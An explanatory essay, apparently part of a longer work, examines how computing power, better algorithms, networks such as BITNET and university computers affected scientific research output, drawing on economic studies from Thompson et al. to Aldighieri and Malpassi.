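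Whether simulation replaced experiments usually depended on what people wanted to learn. Particle physicists wanted facts about nature that their theory did not supply, so computing could make experiments more productive but could not replace them. Aircraft designers wanted to know how a particular shape would behave under laws they already knew. They could compute this well enough to skip many wind tunnel tests for smooth flow, but not for separated flow.

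A whole class of test stopped only in the nuclear case, and it stopped because of a moratorium, before simulation had proved itself. The laboratories, many of which had originally wanted to continue testing, then spent years developing computers and programs good enough to work without explosions. Their task was also easier than that of a designer starting from scratch, because they had to decide whether a weapon still resembled one that had worked, and they had the results of about 1,000 explosions to help them.

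In both engineering cases, many of the remaining experiments, such as shots at the National Ignition Facility and wind tunnel tests of separated flow, now often test the simulation as much as the object. Aircraft makers get more evidence from every new aeroplane that flies, but the United States stopped testing nuclear explosives in 1992, and each change that engineers make to a weapon takes it further from the designs that were tested.

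## What a tenfold increase in computing bought

Calculating an airflow at ten times the Reynolds number takes about 1,000 times as much computing. The relationship between computing and results differs from field to field. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) estimated it for five activities: chess and Go, which programmers have long used to test their machines, and weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration, which have direct economic value.

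For each field they matched a measure of performance with the computing power behind it and fitted a straight line:

*performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)*

The logarithm rises by one whenever computing power grows tenfold, so *b* is the gain from a tenfold increase.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | One-third of a degree Fahrenheit less |
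| Proteins | Accuracy of the predicted structure, out of 100 | 6.7 points |
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points |
| Oil | Share of BP's wells that succeed | 43 percentage points |

Elo ratings measure players' strength by their results against each other. A player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80 percent. The oil figure is a regression estimate that each tenfold increase in computing would have raised BP's success rate by 43 percentage points if wells had stayed equally difficult. The actual rate did not climb that much each time, because wells get harder every year as companies use up the easy prospects.

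Computing power explained between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement, depending on the field. These percentages measure how closely the data fit a regression line and don't establish that computing power caused the improvement. The protein regression has only five data points, and the oil regression uses data from a single company.

### Exponential growth for steady gains

In all five fields, exponential growth in computing produced only linear gains. Making three-day forecasts one degree Fahrenheit more accurate takes three tenfold increases in computing power, or a thousandfold increase in total. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, often given as 18 months. If computing power doubles that often, it grows about a thousandfold in 15 years. Weather forecasters' computing power has grown at about this pace since the 1980s,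 increasing roughly tenfold every five years.

Chess shows why the returns can take this form. Suppose a program has to consider about six replies at each turn. Looking one turn further ahead then multiplies the number of positions by six, so a tenfold increase in speed adds about 1.3 turns, however far ahead the program already looks.

Economists usually assume a power law instead:

*output = A × (computing power)^β*

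With β = 0.3, every tenfold increase in computing doubles the output. An output of 10 grows to 20, 40 and then 80, whereas a linear gain of 10 per step would give 20, 30 and 40.

Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to the same results, and the fit was about as good, so the data do not clearly favour either curve. The shape of the curve also depends on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, since a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A gain of 242 points from ten times the computing multiplies the odds by about four, so the odds follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.6. Similarly, the error of a Monte Carlo estimate follows a power law, while the number of correct digits grows with the logarithm of the computing used.

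Maximum scores also distort the line. A protein prediction that already scores 90 out of 100 can gain only 10 more points, or one and a half steps of 6.7, and BP's success rate could rise by 43 points at most twice. A small gain near the maximum can be a large achievement, because moving from 90 to 95 halves the remaining error.

Equal gains in a score can also differ greatly in value. Making a temperature forecast a third of a degree more accurate rarely matters to someone choosing a coat, but it can determine whether a fruit grower gets a frost warning. A decision to drill for oil can commit a company to spending $100 million or more, according to *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016). If the success rate rises from 40 to 50 percent, the company drills an average of two wells per find instead of two and a half. At $100 million a well, that saves $50 million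 per find.

### How much credit belongs to the hardware

Computing power rose year after year, but so did almost everything else that could improve a forecast. Suppose computing power grew tenfold every five years but contributed nothing, while better methods made forecasts a fifteenth of a degree more accurate each year. The regression would still show a gain of a third of a degree per tenfold increase in computing power, and computing would appear to explain all of the improvement.

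Thompson and colleagues also compared changes in computing and performance instead of levels, to test whether performance improved most when computing grew most. They found a much weaker relationship. Other causes behind the shared trend could explain this, and so could delays, since forecasters can take years to make full use of a new computer.

They nevertheless argue that more computing caused the improvements. This argument is most convincing where practitioners can trace how the extra computing helped. In June 2023, for example, ECMWF halved the grid spacing of its ensemble forecasts from 18 to 9 kilometres, which takes about eight times as much computing. ECMWF attributes that upgrade's largest gains in forecast skill to the finer grid.

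Computing's share of the improvement is harder to isolate over a longer period. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, examined 30 years of forecasts using a simple model of how errors grow and a set of forecasts in which only the observations had changed. Most of the gain in forecast skill came from improvements to the forecast model. Better starting states also contributed a lot around 2000, and additional observations contributed less. But the model improvements include finer grids, which need more computing, and better physics, which mostly needs research.

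### What better algorithms contributed

In some problems, mathematicians have matched the chip makers. Poisson's equation appears throughout physics, and the ENIAC team had to solve a two-dimensional version of it at every time step. On a cube with *n* points along each side, the elimination method of the late 1940s takes a number of operations proportional to *n*⁷. By 1974 a method called multigrid had reduced this to *n*³. It works on coarse and fine grids in turn, because a coarse grid quickly removes errors that stretch across the whole cube and a fine grid removes local ones. With 64 points along each side, the speedup is

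*64⁷ ÷ 64³ = 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million*

or 24 doublings. *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* compares this with 24 doublings of transistor density. If anything, the comparison undersells the mathematics, since 24 doublings at 18 months each take 36 years and the better algorithms took 27. With 128 points along each side, the speedup is 268 million.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced the fastest known exact method for each of 113 problems from 57 textbooks. The methods for nearly half the problems had improved little or not at all, while those for 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. Algorithms had outpaced hardware for 18 percent of the problems at a size of a thousand items, and for 43 percent at a billion. These were textbook problems with exact answers, so the percentages do not apply directly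 to weather models.

Estimates of the hardware's share also depend on which hardware one counts. Mixed-integer programs find the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on a route. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speedup from better software between 1991 and 2015, and about 570,000-fold from hardware over nearly the same period. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar rate for software, whose speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, but puts the gain from Moore's law at only about 1,500-fold. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), researchers who later ran old and new solvers on old and new machines found that the hardware had become about 20 times as fast, and the software about 50 times as fast for mixed-integer programs and nine times as fast for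 a simpler kind.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) reports a similar experiment on programs that decide whether a long list of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. Each program had 15 minutes per problem. The table shows how many of the 200 problems the best program in each group solved.

| | Programs from 1996–2003 | Programs from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
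| Computer from 1999 | 73 | 106 |
| Computer from 2019 | 93 | 195 |

New software alone raised the number of problems solved by 33, a new computer alone raised it by 20, and the two together raised it by 122. More than half of that last gain came from using them together, and no calculation can assign that part to either one. Any claim that computing explains a certain percentage of progress faces the same difficulty. The test problems came from competitions held around 2009 and 2012, which may have favoured the newer programs.

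Chess programs also improved through both faster hardware and better software. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that Stockfish, a modern program, could play at that level on a desktop computer from 1994. The better software improved play about as much as two tenfold increases in computing, or some 480 Elo points at the rate in the regression. Even on new hardware, an older program, Rebel 6, lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*.

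### Whether learned models broke the pattern

A learned weather model can produce a forecast on a single graphics processor, so accurate forecasts no longer seem to require a supercomputer. Part of the computation now happens earlier, during training. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) estimate in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* that GraphCast, a 2023 model, took close to 10²¹ operations to train, over about four weeks on 32 specialised chips. Their own model matched GraphCast's accuracy after 6 × 10¹⁹ training operations, or about six hours on 32 graphics processors.

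Even training GraphCast took a modest amount of computing. LineShine, the supercomputer in Shenzhen, could do 10²¹ operations in under eight minutes at its sustained rate. The computing used in training therefore cannot alone explain what the learned models save. They also benefit from the work that went into the reanalysis archives.

More training improves the weather models. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five designs on the same record and found that their errors followed power laws. For the design that gained most, ten times as much training data, counting repeated passes over the same weather as additional data, cut the average squared error to less than a third. This reduced the typical error by a factor of about 1.8.

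Training repeatedly on the same data eventually stops improving accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues found that accuracy improved steadily across a thousandfold range of training computation, but two larger runs fell short of the accuracy this trend predicted. The larger one had gone through the same 38 years of weather about 14 times, and the most likely explanation is that the model had begun to fit the peculiarities of those years. Faster chips cannot add to the record of past weather, and AlphaFold likewise depended on laboratory measurements. In both fields, learned models meant that greater accuracy no longer required more computing for each prediction, but they made progress depend more on data.

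### When chips improve more slowly

If improving forecasts by another third of a degree always takes ten times as much computing, steady progress depends on computing getting cheaper. As long as its price falls tenfold every five years, a weather service can make one such improvement every five years on a constant budget. If the price stopped falling, a service with $10 million worth of computers would need $100 million worth for the next improvement and $1 billion worth for the one after. If computing power doubled every three years instead of every 18 months, improving forecasts by a full degree would take 30 years rather than 15.

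The slowdown has begun. Transistors are running into physical limits on their size, according to MIT News, and the clock speeds of single processors stopped rising years ago. Since then, most extra speed has come from running more processors at once. LineShine, the leader in November 2026, is about 20 percent faster than El Capitan, from January 2025. Doubling every 18 months would have more than doubled the speed in that time, although two machines are only a rough guide to the trend.

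Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) write in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* that adding processors rarely speeds up a calculation more than a millionfold, even on a supercomputer, and does not reduce the total work. Electricity is also a constraint. *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* estimates that a program comparing every pair among a trillion particles would use about 277 gigawatt-hours just to move the data. Scientists can make such a calculation practical only by finding a method that avoids most of the comparisons.

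In SciTechDaily's *Q&A*, Thompson argues that the gains from Moore's law were so large that specialised chips and other innovations will not make up for them in many fields. The record of algorithms supports this for many problems but not all. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that about half of the standard problems already have exact algorithms whose running time grows as slowly as theory allows. They also find that only about a fifth of 118 problems have become much faster to solve when users accept an approximate answer. Where neither exact nor approximate algorithms can be made much faster, progress will slow as improvement in chips slows, unless researchers can use data in place of calculation, as weather forecasters have begun to do.

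## How computers spread through universities and what happened to research output

Aldighieri and Malpassi (April 2026) studied how computers affected research as a whole, rather than a single kind of calculation such as forecasting or protein simulation. They traced when 184 American universities acquired computers and compared what researchers there published before and after. Their study is the most direct evidence on how quickly computers raised measured research output.

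### The first machines on campus

Aldighieri and Malpassi compiled a record of 2,200 computer installations from 82 surveys, including magazine rosters and inventories for the National Science Foundation (NSF), and about 10,000 pages from university archives. They report that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and George Washington University got the first digital computers in 1951. By 1969 every university in the sample had at least one.

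Cost slowed the spread of computers through universities more than lack of interest did. The UNIVAC I, an early commercial computer, cost $1.5 million in 1951, or about $15 million in 2025 dollars, and took up 382 square feet. Of the 16 universities that had computers before 1955, 12 had built their own. The IBM 650, which went on sale in 1954, was the first computer at 49 universities, 27 percent of the sample. Similar universities could get similar machines years apart. New York University acquired a UNIVAC I in November 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, while the University of Chicago did not get one until the manufacturer donated it in May 1958.

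About half of the computers went into shared centres, partly because the NSF paid for machines only if the whole university could use them. Using another university's computer was difficult. In a 1965 grant proposal, Oregon State University complained that it could exchange data with a computer in Los Angeles for at most an hour and a half a day, and that several of its faculty had travelled there to debug programs. Researchers therefore depended on whatever their own university had, which makes it possible to compare universities with and without computers.

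Britain was still equipping its universities with computers in the mid-1960s. Hansard (1966), the record of Parliament, shows that in five months the government had approved upgrades at seven universities and computers for 21 others.

### Fields that already calculated

Aldighieri and Malpassi searched the text of papers for phrases such as "digital computer" and "Fortran", a programming language, to see which fields used computers. The physical sciences, which they define to include engineering and mathematics, produced over 70 percent of the papers that mentioned computers but only about 40 percent of all searchable papers. The social sciences came next, and the life and health sciences were last.

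They also measured how much researchers in each subject calculated before electronic computers existed, using the share of the subject's papers from 1940 to 1944 that contained terms such as "desk calculator", "slide rule" or "least squares". These shares account for 72 percent of the variation in computer use among 26 broad fields in the early 1960s, and 36 percent among 252 subfields. The link is strong in the physical and social sciences and weak in the life and health sciences, where few papers of the early 1940s mentioned calculation.

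Aldighieri and Malpassi interpret this pattern as latent demand for calculation. The data fit Agar's thesis about existing routines at least as well, because the measure counts calculations that people were already doing, not those they had given up as hopeless. A field whose central problem was far too long to calculate by hand could score low and still badly need a computer. But the two explanations imply different results. If computers only took over existing calculations, researchers should have produced the same kind of paper with less work. The papers should also have become more valuable if computers opened up problems that had been waiting.

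### Comparing universities and subfields

Papers that mention computers receive about 20 percent more citations than others by the same author, and are nearly 50 percent more likely to be among the top 1 percent in their subfield. Scientists may have saved scarce machine time for their most promising problems, so these figures do not show that computers caused the difference. The researchers who took up computers had also published over a fifth more papers than their colleagues even before their universities had a computer.

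A better test compares whole universities, including researchers who did not use the computer. A difference-in-differences comparison takes the change in research output at universities that got a computer and subtracts the change at universities that had not yet got one. The result is misleading if the universities that bought computers were also hiring more scientists or winning more grants. Aldighieri and Malpassi therefore add a third comparison, between subfields that had relied heavily on calculation in 1940–44 and subfields that had not.

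In this invented example, university A installs a computer in 1955, and university B has none until 1966. The table gives the number of papers each published in 1955 and 1965.

| | Calculation-heavy subfields | Other subfields | Ratio in 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University A | 100 → 210 | 100 → 140 | 1.50 |
| University B | 100 → 150 | 100 → 120 | 1.25 |

*estimated effect = (210 ÷ 140) ÷ (150 ÷ 120) = 1.20*

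Research output grew faster at University A than at B in both the calculation-heavy subfields and the rest, perhaps because A had more money. Dividing the growth of A's calculation-heavy subfields by the growth of its other subfields removes that advantage. Calculation-heavy subfields also grew faster than the rest at B, which had no computer, and dividing A's ratio by B's removes that difference. This leaves a gain of 20 percent to attribute to the computer.

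The real estimates average many such comparisons. Ten years after a university installed its first computer, its calculation-heavy subfields had gained this much relative to its other subfields:

| | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | +15% | +22% |
| Social sciences | +10% | +32% |

Before the computers arrived, citations per paper had been almost the same in both groups. Afterward, the number of papers and citations per paper both rose, which supports latent demand over mere cost-cutting as the explanation. In the physical sciences, the number of papers in the top 1 percent by citations rose less, by only about 2 percent relative to other subfields.

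Papers mentioning computers began to appear as soon as a machine was installed. By the tenth year a typical university was publishing about 25 more of them a year, roughly a tenth of its searchable output. The wider gains built up over the decade to 15 percent, an average of 1.4 percent a year. That is small compared with the growth in computing speed, but the gains came much sooner than those from the electric motors David studied, which took four decades to raise factory productivity.

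### Did the other subfields lose?

The triple comparison measures only relative gains, so the same 15 percent could appear if output had stayed flat in calculation-heavy subfields and fallen in the others. To check, Aldighieri and Malpassi compared each subfield with the same subfield at universities that did not yet have a computer. Publications rose by about 31 percent in subfields at the 90th percentile for reliance on calculation and by 17 percent in those at the 10th. Citations per paper rose by 51 and 24 percent, respectively.

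So the other subfields did not shrink, but a 17 percent gain in subjects that had done little calculation is hard to explain if computers helped only by removing a bottleneck in calculation. Those subjects may have found other uses for the machines. Or the universities may have been expanding anyway when they bought computers, and this simpler comparison cannot rule that out. Aldighieri and Malpassi point out that donations and special equipment grants often paid for the machines, which weakens the link between computer purchases and general funding but does not remove it.

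The gap between the two ends of the range is more trustworthy than either figure alone, because an expansion that helped every subject equally would not affect it. For publications, the gap has also been more stable. In slides from March 2026, Aldighieri and Malpassi put the publication gains at 24 and 10 percent. Both figures rose by seven points in the later version, so the gap stayed at 14 points. The gap in citations grew from 17 points to 27.

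### Simulation, methods and older ideas

Computers also changed the kind of research universities did. Aldighieri and Malpassi used a language model to sort about 177,000 papers by method, then trained a simpler program to classify papers whose full text they did not have. The program correctly classified about 82 percent of 10,000 test papers.

After a university got a computer, empirical work (experiments, observations and surveys) made up a smaller share of its papers, although the number of empirical papers kept rising. The shares of papers on methods, such as new algorithms, and of papers reporting simulations grew. Theory's share seems to have grown too, but the estimate is imprecise. Some of the growth in theory was in subjects such as plasma physics, where researchers had long had equations they could not solve. But simulation accounted for only about 1 percent of the classified papers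 from 1951 to 1969, compared with 48 percent for empirical work.

When empirical researchers used computers in these years, it was usually to help with measurement. In one project, researchers tape-recorded children's heart sounds and used a computer to screen the recordings for heart disease.

If some problems couldn't be solved until computers arrived, the papers that solved them should cite old work. Aldighieri and Malpassi find some evidence of this. In papers that mention computers, the oldest reference is on average 1.3 years older than in comparable papers, where it is about 20 years old. They also gave each cited work a "sleeping beauty" score, which is high if researchers mostly ignored the work for years and then cited it heavily. The works cited in papers that mention computers score about 20 percent higher on average, and the oldest references in those papers score 32 percent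 higher.

Part of the age difference may arise because computer papers list more references, and a longer list is more likely to include something very old. Papers list five and a half references on average, and computer papers list about two more than others. The average score is less open to this objection, so it is the better evidence that researchers were reviving neglected ideas. But it comes from comparing papers, not from the staggered arrival of computers, and it does not show that the ideas were neglected for lack of computing.

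### How far to trust the estimates

Only about 10 percent of the papers from 1940 to 1970 in the publication database name the researchers' universities. The study uses about 650,000 of these papers, more than half of them. The papers without a named university would distort the triple comparison only if record-keeping changed as computers arrived, and changed differently in calculation-heavy subfields. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the gap is serious because it affects most of the papers.

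Gaps in the records also make it hard to follow individual scientists. In *General Purpose Technologies and the Evolution of Science*, an earlier presentation of the project, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2025) called the affiliation data "patchy" and their results for individual researchers inconclusive. They planned to study doctoral students next, because they rarely move between universities. NSF's *The Impact of Early Computing Technology on Doctoral Research* records an approved application to use federal data for such a study.

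Aldighieri and Malpassi have direct evidence of the installation date for 74 percent of the computers. For the rest, they used the date of the first survey that listed the machine, which may be a year or more late. If a computer was already running during years that the study counts as before its installation, the measured effect will probably be too small. As a check, they searched papers for the names of particular machines, such as the ILLIAC I at the University of Illinois, and found that mentions began close to the recorded dates.

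The choice of statistical method matters far more. With an older standard method, called two-way fixed effects, getting a computer appears to reduce the number of papers mentioning computers by about two a year. Two newer methods both give an increase of about 5.4. Aldighieri and Malpassi explain that the older method partly uses universities that already have computers as the yardstick for those that have just got one. Suppose an early adopter goes from 10 computer papers a year to 20 while a new adopter goes from none to five. Measured against the early adopter, the new one appears to have lost five papers:

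*5 − 10 = −5*

This explanation is convincing, because installing a computer is very unlikely to have made researchers write fewer papers about using one. The newer methods, which compare a university only with those that still have no computer, have a weakness too. Every university in the sample had a computer by 1969, so the ten-year estimates can only compare universities that installed one by 1958 with a shrinking group that still had none. These early adopters may have been better placed to benefit than a typical university.

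The triple comparison is inconclusive for the life and health sciences. Some of the estimates are close to zero, and some life science subfields were already diverging before the computers arrived. The method depends on comparing subfields where researchers had done different amounts of calculation, and the subfields in these sciences differed little in that respect.

Citations do not directly measure discoveries, because later researchers often cite computer papers as the recognised source of a method or concept, and less often as evidence for a finding. Patents do not cite computer papers more than other papers. Computer papers also do not score higher on a measure of disruption, which is high when later researchers cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on. The study is good evidence that computers led to more papers, and more influential ones, in fields that depended on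 calculation. It provides much less evidence about whether the number of major discoveries rose.

### Why biology came late

In the academic year 1966–67, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked American life scientists how they used computers. *The Life Sciences*, published by the academy, reports that 69 percent did no computing, while 2 percent did 70 percent of the computing. Among those who used computers, 77 percent had started within the previous five years. The committee wrote that the physical sciences had a "two-decade head start" and cited a forecast that by 1968, at universities, physical scientists would need the equivalent of 90 large computers and life scientists 21.

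Biologists had fewer long calculations to do and mostly wanted help with data. Of those who used computers, 93 percent analysed data, and about half used them for nothing else. Many also wanted to record signals from an instrument during an experiment, which a busy central computer could not easily do. Small laboratory machines, such as the PDP-8 from the Digital Equipment Corporation, made this practical. In an hour, one of these did about a twentieth as much computing as an IBM 7090, a large machine of the time. Small machines supplied only 5 percent of the life sciences' computing power but 60 percent of the hours that scientists spent with a computer.

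The committee also argued that computers succeed in a field only once its own scientists understand them. Biologists who used computers had almost the same spread of ages as biologists in general, so the field did not have to wait for a new generation. The committee estimated that 40 to 50 percent of life scientists were using computers by early 1970, up from about 30 percent three years earlier.

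Uptake differed widely within biology. In genetics 49 percent of scientists used computers, compared with 18 percent in morphology, the study of the form of living things. The survey helps to interpret the inconclusive results for life sciences, because computers were spreading quickly and unevenly through biology but the amount of hand calculation in 1940–44 did not predict well where they would spread. The survey also suggests that searching papers for phrases misses a good deal of use. Aldighieri and Malpassi found that fewer than 5 percent of papers mentioned computers in the 1960s, while nearly a third of life scientists were using them at least occasionally.

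Some of biology's demand for computers arose only after 1945, as the amount of data grew. Margaret Dayhoff published an atlas of known protein sequences in 1965. Public databases of genetic sequences followed, and biologists could search and compare them only by computer.

### From the computing centre to the desk

Universities kept adding computers after their first. By 1971 the median university in the sample had installed eight, and one had installed 83. IBM made 58 percent of all the computers in the sample, and the Digital Equipment Corporation made 9 percent.

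Large computers also spread fairly quickly outside universities. Greenstein's *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?* found that between 1968 and 1983 the average mainframe in use in the United States was never more than six or seven years behind the best available. Outdated hardware therefore explains little of the delay in economic benefits. This is consistent with David's explanation that the delay arose because organisations had to change how they worked.

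In the 1980s, workstations gave researchers such as Becke, and many statistics departments, their own fast computers. Personal computers then brought computing to nearly everyone else. In The Technium's *Recent Innovations in the Method*, a collection of scientists' opinions, the biologist David Hillis argues that putting a personal computer on every scientist's desk influenced science more than the first computer simulation. The cosmologist John Barrow adds that big, expensive machines were reserved for the largest problems, while small interactive ones let people explore chaos by trial and error.

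These are recollections, but Lorenz's small computer and Feigenbaum's pocket calculator support Barrow's point. Neither man would have had a strong case for time on a shared mainframe, because neither knew beforehand that there was anything to find.

The effect of personal computers on research output is harder to measure than that of the first mainframes. Economists can look up whether a university had a computing centre in 1958 and when it opened. Personal computers were bought one at a time, and almost every department began buying them around the same time, so few universities were left without them to serve as a comparison.

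## What computer networks and supercomputers did to research output

Unlike personal computers, some early computer networks reached each university on a recorded date. The best-studied is BITNET, an academic network that began in May 1981 with a link between the City University of New York and Yale. It offered email, file transfer and mailing lists, including one for organic chemists. By 1990, 365 American universities had joined (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022, *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*). The directors of computing centres, not individual scientists, decided whether to join, which makes it less likely that universities joined because their research was already growing quickly.

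### Who gained from BITNET

Agrawal and Goldfarb's *Restructuring Research* (2006) examined 16,495 papers from seven leading electrical engineering journals, published from 1981 to 1991. It took every possible pair of 270 American universities and compared those in which both had joined BITNET with the rest. Two universities were about 40 percent more likely to publish together in a given year once both had joined. Such papers were rare to begin with, so this amounts to roughly one more collaborating pair a year for every 1,500 pairs.

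Collaboration between two universities did not rise until both had joined BITNET, even if one already had. This is evidence against the idea that BITNET universities were simply becoming more inclined to collaborate. The largest gain, 133 percent, was between top-ranked and middle-ranked universities, especially when they were close together, like the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University. Email seems to have helped most when researchers could also meet in person.

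Agrawal and Goldfarb acknowledge that they cannot tell whether BITNET raised engineers' productivity overall. The seven journals published no more papers at the end of the period than at the start, so the extra papers from middle-ranked universities displaced papers from other institutions.

In *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009) followed 3,771 life scientists at 430 institutions and found no significant average effect of BITNET on the number of papers they published. However, women published about 13 percent more papers after their university joined the network, and scientists at universities ranked 26th to 50th published 17 percent more. Scientists at the top 25 did not publish more, but their papers appeared in journals with an 11 percent higher average citation score.

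The version published in a journal the following year, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, covered 3,114 scientists at 314 institutions and did find a positive average effect. The University of Missouri–St. Louis, where two of the economists worked, reported that BITNET raised publications by 18 percent at the lowest-ranked institutions relative to the highest, and by 12 percent for women relative to men. The unequal gains appear in both versions, so they are better supported than the average effect, which depends on the sample. The economists knew when a university had joined BITNET but not which of its scientists used it.

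Wernsdorf and colleagues counted university patents by inventors living within 15 miles of each campus, and compared campuses that had joined BITNET with those that would join later. Joining added about 0.3 patents a year per 100,000 local residents, or 34 percent of the average at connected universities. Many universities had hardly any patents, though, and the estimated increase was only 11 percent in a statistical model better suited to such data.

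The details fit the idea that the network spread knowledge. Most of the extra patents came from inventors who had not worked together before, at universities outside big cities, and all of the increase was in patents linked directly or indirectly to scientific papers. Patenting by company inventors without university ties showed no clear change, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one on universities. The average patent received about 13 percent fewer citations after a university joined, so the additional patents were probably less valuable.

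### Tools or toys?

Hamermesh and Oster (2002) doubted that communication technology had made scholars more productive. *Tools or Toys?* compares articles in three major economics journals from 1970–79 with articles from 1992–96. Economists in different cities wrote together far more often in the later period, but their joint articles did worse than those by economists in the same place. In theory, better communication should have narrowed this gap, but it did not. Hamermesh and Oster suggest that the technology is partly a consumer good, which people use because they enjoy working with distant friends, even if the work is no better for it.

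Ding and colleagues point out that comparing two periods does not show which authors had the technology, or when. The BITNET studies mostly avoid this problem. A lower average is also compatible with a larger total. Cheap email makes it worthwhile to try projects that would not have justified the phone calls and flights, and those projects can be weaker than average and still add to the total. The additional BITNET patents fit this description.

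### Universities with and without a supercomputer

Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output*, asked whether departments do better when their university owns a supercomputer. They used a survey of 212 American institutions from 2005–06 and counted a university as having a supercomputer if it had appeared on the TOP500 list between 2000 and 2006. For each of eight disciplines, they estimated

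*efficiency = actual output ÷ greatest output possible with the same inputs*

The inputs were the number of faculty and the average entrance test score of new graduate students. The outputs were papers and doctorates. If the best departments with the same inputs could produce 60 papers and 12 doctorates, a department that produces 30 papers and six doctorates has an efficiency of 0.5.

The table shows the range in which average efficiency probably lies, after correcting for bias in the method. The method differs between disciplines, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

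| Discipline | With a supercomputer | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.56–0.61 | 0.19–0.20 |
| Civil engineering | 0.51–0.55 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Physics | 0.81–0.84 | 0.55–0.60 |
| History | 0.80–0.82 | 0.77–0.79 |
| English | 0.77–0.79 | 0.76–0.78 |
| Ecology | 0.53–0.56 | 0.53–0.56 |
| Computer science | 0.25–0.28 | 0.35–0.37 |
| Economics | 0.44–0.47 | 0.55–0.58 |

The large gaps in chemistry, physics and civil engineering are expected, since researchers in those fields run big simulations. The result for history is odd, though Apon and colleagues mention that some historians use supercomputers to analyse digitised texts. They also warn that the result may be spurious. The test for history covered only seven departments with a supercomputer and nine without.

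If the gap in history is real, it more likely reflects the kind of university that buys a supercomputer than historians' use of one. Such universities tend to be rich, and they may also have better libraries, lighter teaching loads and more famous professors. The study's inputs include none of these. The same advantages could explain part of the gap in chemistry, but probably not all of it, because the gap is about 40 points in chemistry and only about three in history, and in economics it is reversed. We cannot use the history result to work out how much to subtract, though, because money for laboratories matters more to chemists than to historians. Apon and colleagues state that their method cannot test for causation.

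Wang, Huynh and Tang (2026), in *Powering Innovation*, used a stronger design, a difference-in-differences comparison of universities with and without high-performance computing platforms. They found that the platforms significantly improved what they call innovation efficiency, partly by attracting leading researchers. But when a researcher moves to a university with a better computer, output rises there and falls at the university they left, which may be in the comparison group. The estimate would then exceed the gain to research overall.

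### Projects that got less than they needed

In *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, Boudou and McKeon (2024) avoid the problem of rich universities by studying XSEDE, a programme through which the US National Science Foundation gave researchers time on shared supercomputers. A committee first judged how much computing each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Demand always exceeded supply, so administrators then used a formula to cut the awards. Two projects with the same needs could therefore receive different amounts of computing time, depending on how busy the machines were that quarter.

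Among 711 projects from 2015 to 2022, giving a project an extra 10 percentage points of the computing it needed led to about 15 percent more papers, or roughly one more than the average of 6.4. The average award covered 90 percent of the need, so raising it to 100 percent means 11 percent more computing. The number of papers therefore rose more than proportionally, which is surprising because Thompson, Ge and Manso found steeply diminishing returns in weather forecasting and chess. One possible reason is that a simulation that stops nine-tenths of the way through may yield no paper. The sample leaves out projects with no identifiable papers, so it cannot show whether more computing rescued projects that would otherwise have failed.

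The extra computing also changed what people worked on. With 10 more points, researchers chose topics that other users of the programme studied about 5 percent less often, and their papers covered a wider range of concepts. Boudou and McKeon also report a move to newer topics, but only for the paper with the newest topics in each project. The evidence for this is weak, since chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten, and the average age of the topics did not change. Journal quality did not change, but the least-cited paper in each project received fewer citations. That could mean the work was weaker, or simply that unpopular topics have fewer researchers who might cite it.

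### Why did research productivity fall?

If computers and networks helped researchers this much, research as a whole should have become more productive. The best-known measurement points the other way. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb define

*research productivity = rate of improvement ÷ effective number of researchers*

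"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" finds that research productivity in the American economy as a whole has fallen by about 5 percent a year since the 1930s, halving roughly every 13 years. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistor density on computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, even though chip designers have always been heavy users of computers.

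Computing may still have helped, because research productivity might have fallen faster without it. But the decline suggests that the help was modest compared with whatever was lowering productivity. Even if every field had shared the gain of 1.4 percent a year that Aldighieri and Malpassi found in calculation-heavy subfields, it would have offset little more than a quarter of a 5 percent annual decline. The comparison is rough because Aldighieri and Malpassi counted papers, while Bloom and his colleagues measured economic and technical growth.

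One explanation is that problems get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, as oil companies did with their wells. Another is that when many more people work on the same questions, they duplicate each other's efforts and each adds less. A third is that research has improved in ways the statistics don't measure. For example, a more accurate storm warning saves lives but may add little to measured economic output.

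Part of the decline also comes from the definition, which counts improvement as a percentage. Weather forecasts gain about a day of lead time per decade. Going from five days to six is a 20 percent improvement, while going from six to seven is 17 percent. A weather service with a constant staff would therefore appear to become less productive despite steady progress.

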